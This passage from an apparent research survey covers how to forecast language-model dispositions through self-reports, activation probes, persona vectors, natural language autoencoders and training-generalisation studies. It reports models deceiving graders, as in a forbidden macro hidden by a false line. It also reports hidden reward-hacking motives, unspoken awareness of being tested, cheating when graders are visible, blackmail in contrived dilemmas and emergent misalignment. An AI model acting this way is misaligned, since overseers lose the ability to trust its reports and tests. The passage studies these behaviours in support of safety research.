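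The fine-tuned models that called themselves harmful are harder to reconcile with the other findings. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations compare conditions within one model, so they can't show whether self-ratings reflect overall differences in harmfulness between models. Their PropensityBench results do allow that comparison, and models with very different rates of misbehaviour all gave the same denial. Fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour enough for its self-description to reflect the change, or it may remove the habit of denial along with the good behaviour. Researchers could test this by training models to misbehave by different amounts while continuing to train them to describe themselves as harmless, then checking whether their self-ratings still followed their behaviour.

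For now, a company that asks its agent whether it would lie about reading 300 letters should give little weight to a "no". If a company can't measure its own model, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar one, or showing the model the actual task and asking what AI agents in general would do.

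## Reading dispositions from a model's internal activity

A company that can't rely on its agent's own answer about the 300 letters could examine the agent's internal activity instead, but only if it has the model's weights. In principle, an internal reading could distinguish two models that have given the same answers in every test. To be useful for forecasting, the reading has to change when the disposition changes and should change little for other reasons.

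### Finding, reading and testing a direction

To find a direction for politeness, for example, a researcher can tell a model to be polite, ask it some questions and average its activations. She then tells it to be rude, asks the same questions and averages again. The direction is the first average minus the second.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the polite average is (4, 2, 5) and the rude average is (1, 2, 1), the difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction

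d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

To take a reading from a new activation, she projects it onto the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the activation (2, 7, 3), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The polite average has a reading of 6.4 and the rude average 1.4, so this activation is a little less than halfway from rude to polite. The 7 doesn't affect the reading because the two averages had the same middle number.

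She tests the direction by steering. Adding 2d to the activation gives (3.2, 7, 4.6) and raises the reading by 2, to 5.6. If the model becomes more polite when she adds the direction and ruder when she subtracts it, the direction helps to produce politeness. If the model's politeness doesn't change, she may have found a pattern that only accompanies politeness. She also has to check that the model still writes sensibly, since a large enough change in any direction will make it produce nonsense.

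In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They wrote five system prompts that called for each trait and five that opposed it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. This gave them 150 activations for each set of five prompts, all taken at the last token before the model's reply. They used the layer where steering changed the model's output strongly without making it incoherent.

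A direction found this way picks up everything that differs between the two sets of activations. If the polite answers were also longer, the direction would partly track length. Training the model to write longer answers could then raise its politeness reading without making it more polite.

A probe finds a direction by fitting it to labelled examples. The most common kind estimates the probability that an activation h has the property as σ(w · h + b), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to match the labels. A forecaster can use a probability more easily than a raw score such as 3.6. But a probe can also end up measuring text length if length happens to correlate with the labels.

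### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used contrasts of this kind to find directions for character traits, which they called persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin report that these vectors predicted and controlled the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. They suggest this is because fine-tuning can act like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, whatever the prompt. If that vector points along an existing direction for a trait, training has much the same effect as steering. For example, if training adds (0.6, 1, 0.8) to every activation in the politeness example, every reading rises by 1.

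A developer can use the same idea to forecast the effect of a dataset before training on it. She runs the dataset's answers through the model, averages their readings, and compares the result with the average for the model's own answers to the same questions. If the model's answers average 3 on politeness and the dataset's average 2, training should make the model ruder. She can also use the difference to rank datasets by how far they are likely to shift the trait. She can't predict how often the trained model will be rude unless she has already measured how readings relate to the rate of rude answers.

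Nghiem and colleagues tested a persona vector for evil as an alarm during training. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved copies along the way, counting a copy as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. On datasets not used to set the alarm, it missed 3.7% of the dangerous copies and went off for 25.5% of the safe ones. If 50 out of 1,000 copies were dangerous, the alarm would go off for about 48 of them and about 242 safe copies, so about one alarm in six would be correct.

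Their own monitor combined the readings for all seven traits. It missed 1.8% of dangerous copies and went off for 2.0% of safe ones, so about seven in ten alarms would be real in the same situation. The choice of traits mattered, because a monitor built on seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous copies.

However, even the better monitor gave little advance warning. It went off before the bad behaviour in only four of the 24 training runs that turned dangerous. In 16 it went off at the same saved copy as the bad behaviour, and in the other four it went off later. It also needed data from similar models. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous copy, and after they refitted it with data from that model, it still missed 16.4%.

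Failing to find a direction for a trait is weak evidence that a model can't show the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard method could not extract one direction from a model, but the researchers recovered it by borrowing a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version. Post-training may leave the direction for an unwanted trait in place and only reduce how much the trait shows. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found this pattern in an OLMo model, where most of the suppression happened during preference tuning.

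### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from its default character. For each of three models, they averaged the activations while the model answered questions as itself, then subtracted the average over the many characters it could play. Those characters, which include analysts and ghosts, vary mainly along a direction that runs from teacher to demon. The new axis closely matched that direction.

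Steering along the axis changed which character the model adopted. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to comply with prompts that cast them as a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

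Lu and colleagues then tracked the reading over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted away when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether the model was conscious.

So a long conversation isn't enough to cause drift. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A forecaster should therefore consider the latest message before the number of turns. Length still matters indirectly, because someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for an hour sends different messages from someone who has just arrived.

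Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its reading started far from the Assistant. The reading returned to the normal range after a series of ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the runs.

To test whether the reading forecasts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 conversation openings by combining 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The reading during the opening correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, and models near the Assistant end very rarely gave any. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon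 gave more harmful answers. A low reading is therefore a good reason to check a conversation, but predicting what the model will do also requires knowing which character has replaced the Assistant.

The drift sometimes had serious consequences. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B went from cautious support to endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this with activation capping, which sets a minimum reading τ:

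h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis. If the reading h · v is below the minimum τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. With a minimum of 5 in the politeness example, a reading of 3.6 would become 5 and a reading of 6.4 would stay the same. Capping several layers together reduced harmful replies to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of ability. In a replay of the distressing conversation, the capped model recognised the emergency.

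This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour as well as correlating with it. But the three models are open-weight and well behind the frontier, none reasoned before answering, and no real users took part.

### Features that forecast and features that detect

An activation may indicate that the text so far is rude without indicating whether the model will be rude later. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about current behaviour is separate from information about future behaviour. The study used four open-weight models that reason in writing before they answer, and six behaviours, including refusing requests, siding with a user who is in the wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

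The researchers first estimated how likely each behaviour was at each point in a response. They sampled ten responses to every prompt and found that between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and behaviour, produced the behaviour in some responses but not others. They then cut each response off after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times. If the model complied with a request in seven of the ten endings, they gave that point in the reasoning a 70% probability of compliance. Tiny differences in wording could change this probability. For one request, a response that started "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance, while one that started "Alright, so I need to" had a 40% chance.

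They trained one probe to estimate these probabilities from the activation at the end of each sentence. They trained a second, otherwise identical probe only on activations from the final answer, where the behaviour had already happened. Researchers usually make steering directions from activations in finished answers like these.

The first probe predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64–91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. The second did significantly worse during the reasoning, though it caught up as the answer approached. The model therefore seems to represent "this text is a refusal" differently from "this is heading for a refusal", and using the first representation to predict refusals will give poor forecasts.

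The first probe's probabilities were off by about 10 to 20 points for free-form answers and 20 to 30 for multiple-choice questions. Some of this error is measurement noise, because each measured rate came from only ten endings. Even a perfect forecast of 50% would miss the measured rate by about 12 points on average. Both errors were smaller than those from guessing randomly or always predicting the dataset average. A tougher baseline would be another language model that reads the same unfinished reasoning, since a person can often tell where an argument is going without seeing any activations.

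Kortukov and colleagues also used the forecasts to control the models. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and a slightly more powerful probe picked the one most or least likely to lead to the behaviour. In one test, models chose between options, one of which showed a preference for immediate rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally chose that option 46% of the time. Picking sentences this way could lower that to 5% or raise it to 89%. The effect was sometimes small. For example, wealth-seeking in gpt-oss-20b fell only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

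For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, picking sentences this way controlled behaviour about as strongly as ordinary steering and damaged the writing less. For gpt-oss-20b, ordinary steering was stronger on three of the six behaviours and broke nearly all the output on the other three. These results show that the probe forecasts well enough to be useful, but because picking sentences never alters an activation, they leave open whether the model itself uses what the probe reads.

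These forecasts also come late, because the probe only works once the model is in the situation and has started reasoning. The researchers also trained it on other prompts of the same kind. The company could use the probe during an overnight job to predict that the agent is about to make a false report, but couldn't use it to predict a month ahead how often that will happen unless it already had the month's letters.

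### Readings that moved when answers did not

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares internal readings with behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful and kept the rest correct. He asked each version 30 questions, in six wordings each, about whether it would take resources or powers that its task didn't need. Separately, he read the power-seeking direction using code published by Nghiem and colleagues.

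The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers. The internal reading is a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful version. The other columns show the drop in the share of answers that turned down the extra resources.

| Harmful share of training answers | Internal power-seeking reading | Fall with reasoning off (points) | Fall with reasoning on (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
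| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

A tester who left reasoning on would have seen no clear change in behaviour until 90% of the training answers were harmful, although the internal reading began to rise at 25%. Each row of the table is a separate training run, so the table doesn't show that a single model's internal reading changes before its behaviour does.

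The reading also had no advantage over observing the model's behaviour with reasoning off. Kaplan took the reading from the prompt, before any reasoning, and it matched what the model did when it answered straight away. Kaplan treats it as a measure of what the model has learned, and advises against using it to predict what the model will say after reasoning. Someone who used the 71% in the third row as a forecast for a model with reasoning on would have expected a large fall, but there was almost none.

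In a separate run at the 75% dose, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after about 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a stock sentence also seemed to have some effect, though that result is less certain. It isn't clear why reasoning makes such a difference. One possibility is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to influence the answer again.

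The bigger problem for internal readings is that harmless training also moved them. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model more inclined to take extra resources. Adding harmful answers then shifted the reading further, but only by about half as much. A developer who compared each version with the original model would therefore find both readings alarming, although only the harmful version behaved worse. Kaplan recommends training a second copy on harmless data of the same kind and comparing the two. He also found that repeating a training run with a different random seed changed the power-seeking reading by about 16% of the full shift, so small differences mean little.

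Nghiem and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on good and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In two of the four models, the good advice moved the seven readings about two thirds as far as the dangerous advice did, or slightly further. Their monitor could still usually distinguish the two because it used the pattern across all seven traits and was trained on labelled examples. The effect of the good advice is a reason not to take the name of any single direction too literally. "Power-seeking" is the researchers' label for a contrast between two sets of prompts, and fine-tuning can move a model along that contrast in ways unrelated to seeking power.

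### Translating activations into text

With all the methods so far, researchers have to decide what to look for in advance. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a written description of an activation, which may mention something nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models. Training works like this:

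1. The model being studied reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives that activation in place of a word and writes a short explanation of it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the original activation.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to close reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

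The score is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An explanation can score well without being readable or even being about the text, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. To make readable explanations more likely, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information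 was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. Some of the explanations' style, and perhaps some of their content, still comes from Claude's guesses about how models think.

Editing the explanations gave causal evidence. The explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activity at the end of the line about grabbing a carrot mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model completed the couplet with a rhyme for "mouse", though some of the lines were odd.

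The explanations also helped researchers trace a strange behaviour to its source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Once they knew about those examples, they could expect similar switches in other languages.

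### Hidden motives and unstated suspicions

To test whether the explanations help uncover a hidden motive, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have one. The model was first trained on invented documents about a study listing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score answers in training. It then learned to exploit most of those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. An AI auditor investigated the model and succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour.

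Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

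This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six cases, and the setup helped it. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had already found signs of the motive. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights contained the invented study, and its explanations may have drawn on those weights as well as on the activation. This matters less for finding the motive than for learning what the model was representing at a particular moment.

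The second main use is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail the engineer and showed no suspicion in its reasoning, while an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced any in that test, and on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

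Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect its suspicion. Signs of suspicion became more common when they steered the model towards awareness of a test, and less common when they steered it away. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests either reduced the signs or left them the same. These results suggest the method can show which of two tests a model finds more suspicious. It doesn't give the true rate of suspicion, because the researchers counted a transcript as suspicious if the explanation for even one of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. On the blackmail test, the method found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

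The explanations also contain many invented details. According to one, the text about the carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in it. An explanation of a passage about Korean history might get the dynasty right but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check directly. The same patterns may not hold for claims about the model's motives. The researchers recommend treating the explanations as a source of hypotheses and confirming them by other means, as they did with the Russian replies.

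The method also takes a lot of compute, about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so a company couldn't use it to read everything its agent does overnight. The company could instead use a probe that needs little compute to flag suspicious moments, and then describe only the activations from those moments.

### Whether partial explanations are enough

Many researchers once hoped to go much further and explain a network completely, including what each part does and how the parts combine to produce behaviour. With such an explanation, a forecaster could predict what a model would do in an untested situation, much as an engineer can calculate whether an unbuilt bridge will stand.

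In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers turned away from that aim. Their post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for choosing the problems that matter most for making advanced AI go well, and says this approach has already shown more promise. Its motivating example is work at Anthropic that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can steer a model this way once they have a direction that works, without knowing what the rest of the network is doing.

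A detailed but incomplete explanation of a model can still leave gaps in prediction. Suppose researchers had a list of the main function of every neuron, the smallest unit of a network. Suppose also, for illustration, that each neuron performs its main function 99% of the time and that a reply depends on 50 neurons. If the exceptions are independent, all 50 neurons perform their main functions only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Many of the exceptions might be harmless. But if they cluster in unusual situations, the list would predict behavior well in ordinary situations, which testing already covers, and fail in the unusual ones, where forecasters need it most.

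The same worry applies to the methods above. If an autoencoder captures 70% of the variation in a model's activations, nobody knows whether the other 30% is noise or the evidence that would have revealed a hidden disposition. Lu and colleagues' map of characters accounts for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

A partial explanation can still support good forecasts, just as a doctor can predict the effect of aspirin without fully understanding the body. The probes for future behaviour read very little of the network and were right most of the time. For known behaviours, it makes sense to judge a method by whether its forecasts beat a good baseline, even if its explanation is incomplete. Completeness matters more for ruling out a disposition that nobody has thought of, because a monitor that catches every kind of misbehaviour in its training data may still miss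 a new kind.

Even a partial reading can reveal misbehaviour that a model's written output hides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview. A training task forbade macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. The researchers found this without an account of the rest of the network, but they would have to check many more transcripts to learn how often the model does such things.

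## Predicting how training will change a disposition

Tests, self-reports and internal readings require a model that already exists, but a developer choosing training data has to predict the dispositions of a model she hasn't trained yet, including in situations the data doesn't cover. A fairly small experiment in 2025 showed how hard this is.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight selected questions about other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*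 reports that the model advised a bored user to try random expired medications, and that its money-making tips all involved theft and violence.

A control model trained on secure code didn't change in this way, so practice at coding wasn't the cause. A second control was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws in order to teach a security class. It almost never gave misaligned answers, so the change depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

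Before publishing, the researchers showed colleagues in the field a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The colleagues rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are weaker evidence that the results were hard to predict than a failed forecast would be, since the colleagues didn't have to predict a rate from a description of the training data. But the ratings make it hard to argue that the results were obvious in advance.

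Some of the same researchers then found stranger cases, which they called weird generalisation. The model that learned archaic bird names also asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home. Another model learned to behave like the friendly Terminator of the later films. When told in the prompt that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous aims of that film's Terminator, though no training example had shown them. Anyone who knows the films can understand this result afterwards, but to predict it, a forecaster would have had to think of asking how the model would behave if told the year was 1984.

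### Why bad behaviour spreads

Researchers at OpenAI traced the misaligned answers to a GPT-4o feature that is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona" feature. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. This fits the persona selection model, since switching back to a familiar character should be easier than rebuilding one.

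Another group of researchers asked why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes misaligned in general, instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. They produced a model that learned only the narrow behaviour, but they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to general misalignment. The general solution also fitted the training data better for a given amount of change to the weights. On this account, bad behaviour spreads because general misalignment is easier to learn than bad behaviour confined to one subject.

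Both explanations could be true, because an existing feature for a nasty character would be one reason the general solution is easy. The character explanation is more useful to a forecaster, because she can ask what an example suggests about the speaker before any training. To find out which solution is easier, she has to train both versions, and by then she could have trained the one she wanted and tested it.

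She can't predict from either explanation where the spread will stop. In August 2026, as Astral Codex Ten describes, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst reinforcement learning tasks they could find, such as tasks that mainly taught a model to cheat. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily. But it was no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

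Analogies with people are an unreliable guide to how training will generalize. Many people who cheat in exams would never help a terrorist, which fits this result, but many programmers write insecure code without admiring Hitler, and models trained to write such code sometimes praised him. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the usual vocabulary is part of the problem, and proposes describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can activate. "Cheats when it sees a grader" is closer to that kind of description than "dishonest", and would have described Hacker Opus better.

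### Asking for the bad behaviour

The persona explanation predicts, against common sense, that bad behaviour will no longer spread if the training prompts ask for it. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the bad answers in the training data and removes the request when people start to use the model.

The security-class control had already shown the effect for insecure code, so the prediction has to be tested on other traits. In October 2025, two groups published experiments on a range of them. In one experiment, a model was trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying that it always spoke Spanish. Without the prompt, it answered in English but still used capitals, the habit that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

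The following month, Anthropic reported a test in reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks had also begun to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When the researchers changed one line of the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, the later misalignment fell by 75–90%, although the models still cheated in over 99% of cases.

The prediction held for new traits and for a different kind of training, but the persona explanation isn't the only one that fits. A prompt that asks for Spanish already makes Spanish likely, so training has less to change in the weights. That alone could explain why the habit doesn't spread.

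The method also has practical limits. A developer has to know which bad behaviour her data contains before she can ask for it. The behaviour may also come back when a later prompt resembles the training prompts, as it did for the models in *Conditional misalignment*. The prediction gives only the direction of the change, so Anthropic could not have used it to tell whether to expect 75% or 20%.

### Training on reasons

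Getting good behaviour to spread is a separate problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of runs on average. They then trained it further on different datasets and measured the rate again.

| Further training | Size (tokens) | Misaligned runs |
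|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row surprised them because the rate barely fell, even though every example showed an assistant declining to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do. The last row is even more striking because the assistant in those examples only talks to a user and never has to act.

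The model trained on the advice data also misbehaved less on a broader automated audit than the models trained on lookalike dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the lookalikes, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. If a developer trains a model on data close to her test, the test therefore no longer predicts how the model will behave in other situations.

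Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from examples of good conduct alone. That is plausible, but their data doesn't establish it. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no further training. So most of the improvement came from the rewriting, which may have added better reasons but probably improved the answers in other ways too.

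An experiment in their appendix works like inoculation prompting in reverse. During training, they told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals but followed this with well-behaved answers, and misalignment fell by more. The persona explanation would suggest this result, because good conduct is stronger evidence about a character who has been told to be ruthless.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement from this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, the models didn't fully connect what they learned to themselves. The trained models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

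In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on some data generalizes widely, but training on most of their lookalike data didn't, and they tested only a handful of contrived scenarios on fairly old models. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model learning to cheat from tasks that reward cheating. A developer with a new dataset should probably expect a narrow effect until tests that differ from the training data show a broader one.

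According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and humility into ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on deception and reward hacking. These gains spread widely across subjects, though benchmarks may share features that real use lacks.

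### The same data, different models

A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data can fail because the effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different principles.

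Which model writes the training answers can also affect a disposition. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the examples that show a trait often works surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples left both traits in place, but having a different model write the answers removed them. Something about the first model's answers was passing the traits on, but Engels and Nanda don't know what. A forecaster who searched the filtered data for blackmail would have found no reason to expect the trait.

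The economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Training for Alignment* that when training in some situations shifts an agent's general leaning, the trainer's best policy is usually to over-correct. For a simplified example, suppose a model overstates its confidence by 20 percentage points on every subject, and training on medicine moves its confidence on other subjects halfway towards what it learns there. If the developer trains it to be accurate about medicine, it will still overstate its confidence by 10 points elsewhere. To make it accurate elsewhere, she would have to train it to understate its confidence in medicine by 20 points. Her best choice is between these two, with the model understating its confidence in medicine by less than 20 points.

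This only works if the leaning is general. Gao and Wolitzky also show that if the agent could have any pattern of leanings across situations, the benefit of generalisation disappears, and the trainer should just correct the agent's leanings in the situations she can reach. If her objective is pessimistic enough, she may do best not to train at all. Hacker Opus behaved one way for graders and another way for everyone else, which suggests that developers can't assume a leaning is general.

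### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can at least read the answers her model will learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a habit that tends to accompany high scores can spread even if it did nothing to earn them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, calculate how fast. They give each reply a trait score s, such as 1 if it follows a hint from the user and 0 if it doesn't. They also give it a weight ω, which is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

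change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive when training makes replies that show the trait more likely. In the second term, Δs is the change in the score of the same reply, and E is the average over the model's replies before the step. This term is zero for scores that depend only on the text, because a reply that follows a hint still follows it after training. It can be nonzero for scores based on the model's activations, since the same text may produce different activations in the updated model. Biologists call the full equation the Price equation, which was published in 1970 to describe how traits change under natural selection.

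Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that each come with a hint. The hints are right 80% of the time, and only correct answers earn a reward. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and the probability of every wrong answer by 0.9.

| Reply | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, correct | 40% | 44% |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | 9% |
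| Ignores the hint, correct | 10% | 11% |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 40% | 36% |

The share of replies that follow the hint rises from 50% to 53%, even though the reward was not based on hints. The covariance is 0.53 − (1 × 0.50) = 0.03, which matches the increase of 3 percentage points.

Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, they gave the trained models only wrong hints. The models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every one. Each question had four options, so a model that guesses is right only a quarter of the time and does better by following a hint that is right half the time.

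The estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change, but a developer couldn't use them as a forecast. Calculating ω requires the updated model's probabilities, so the training step must already have happened. The equation is also true by definition, so the close match mainly shows that its terms can be estimated well from samples. A developer could still apply the idea before training by checking whether the replies that score well show more of an unwanted trait than the replies that don't. That would suggest which way the first steps will push the trait, but the check would reveal nothing about a trait that never appears in the sampled replies.

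Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has the more ambitious aim of identifying which training pressures make misaligned traits more common. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, describes those pressures as measurable quantities, and the team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. A separate essay, *Physics of RL*, presents the hypothesis that one such pressure, more varied training, makes reward-seeking more likely.

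A simple count shows why the variety of training tasks might matter. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts at one kind of task, using a habit specific to that task in 99% of them and reasoning about the grader in 1%. Training then reinforces the habit 9,900 times and the reasoning 100 times. If the same 10,000 attempts are spread over 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, training reinforces each habit only 99 times but still reinforces the reasoning 100 times, because the reasoning works on every task. If the model reasoned about the grader in only 0.1% of attempts, it would take about 1,000 kinds of task for the reasoning to be reinforced about as often as each habit.

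This leaves out a lot, including how early successes change what the model tries next. *Physics of RL* uses a fuller toy model and finds a similar trade-off, in which enough variety can make up for a low starting rate of reward-seeking. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the starting point matters partly because behaviours the model already produces often have more chances to earn a reward, and so become even more frequent. If that is right, a developer could use earlier training to make reward-seeking rarer before reinforcement learning begins, but she would need to know how rare it has to be.

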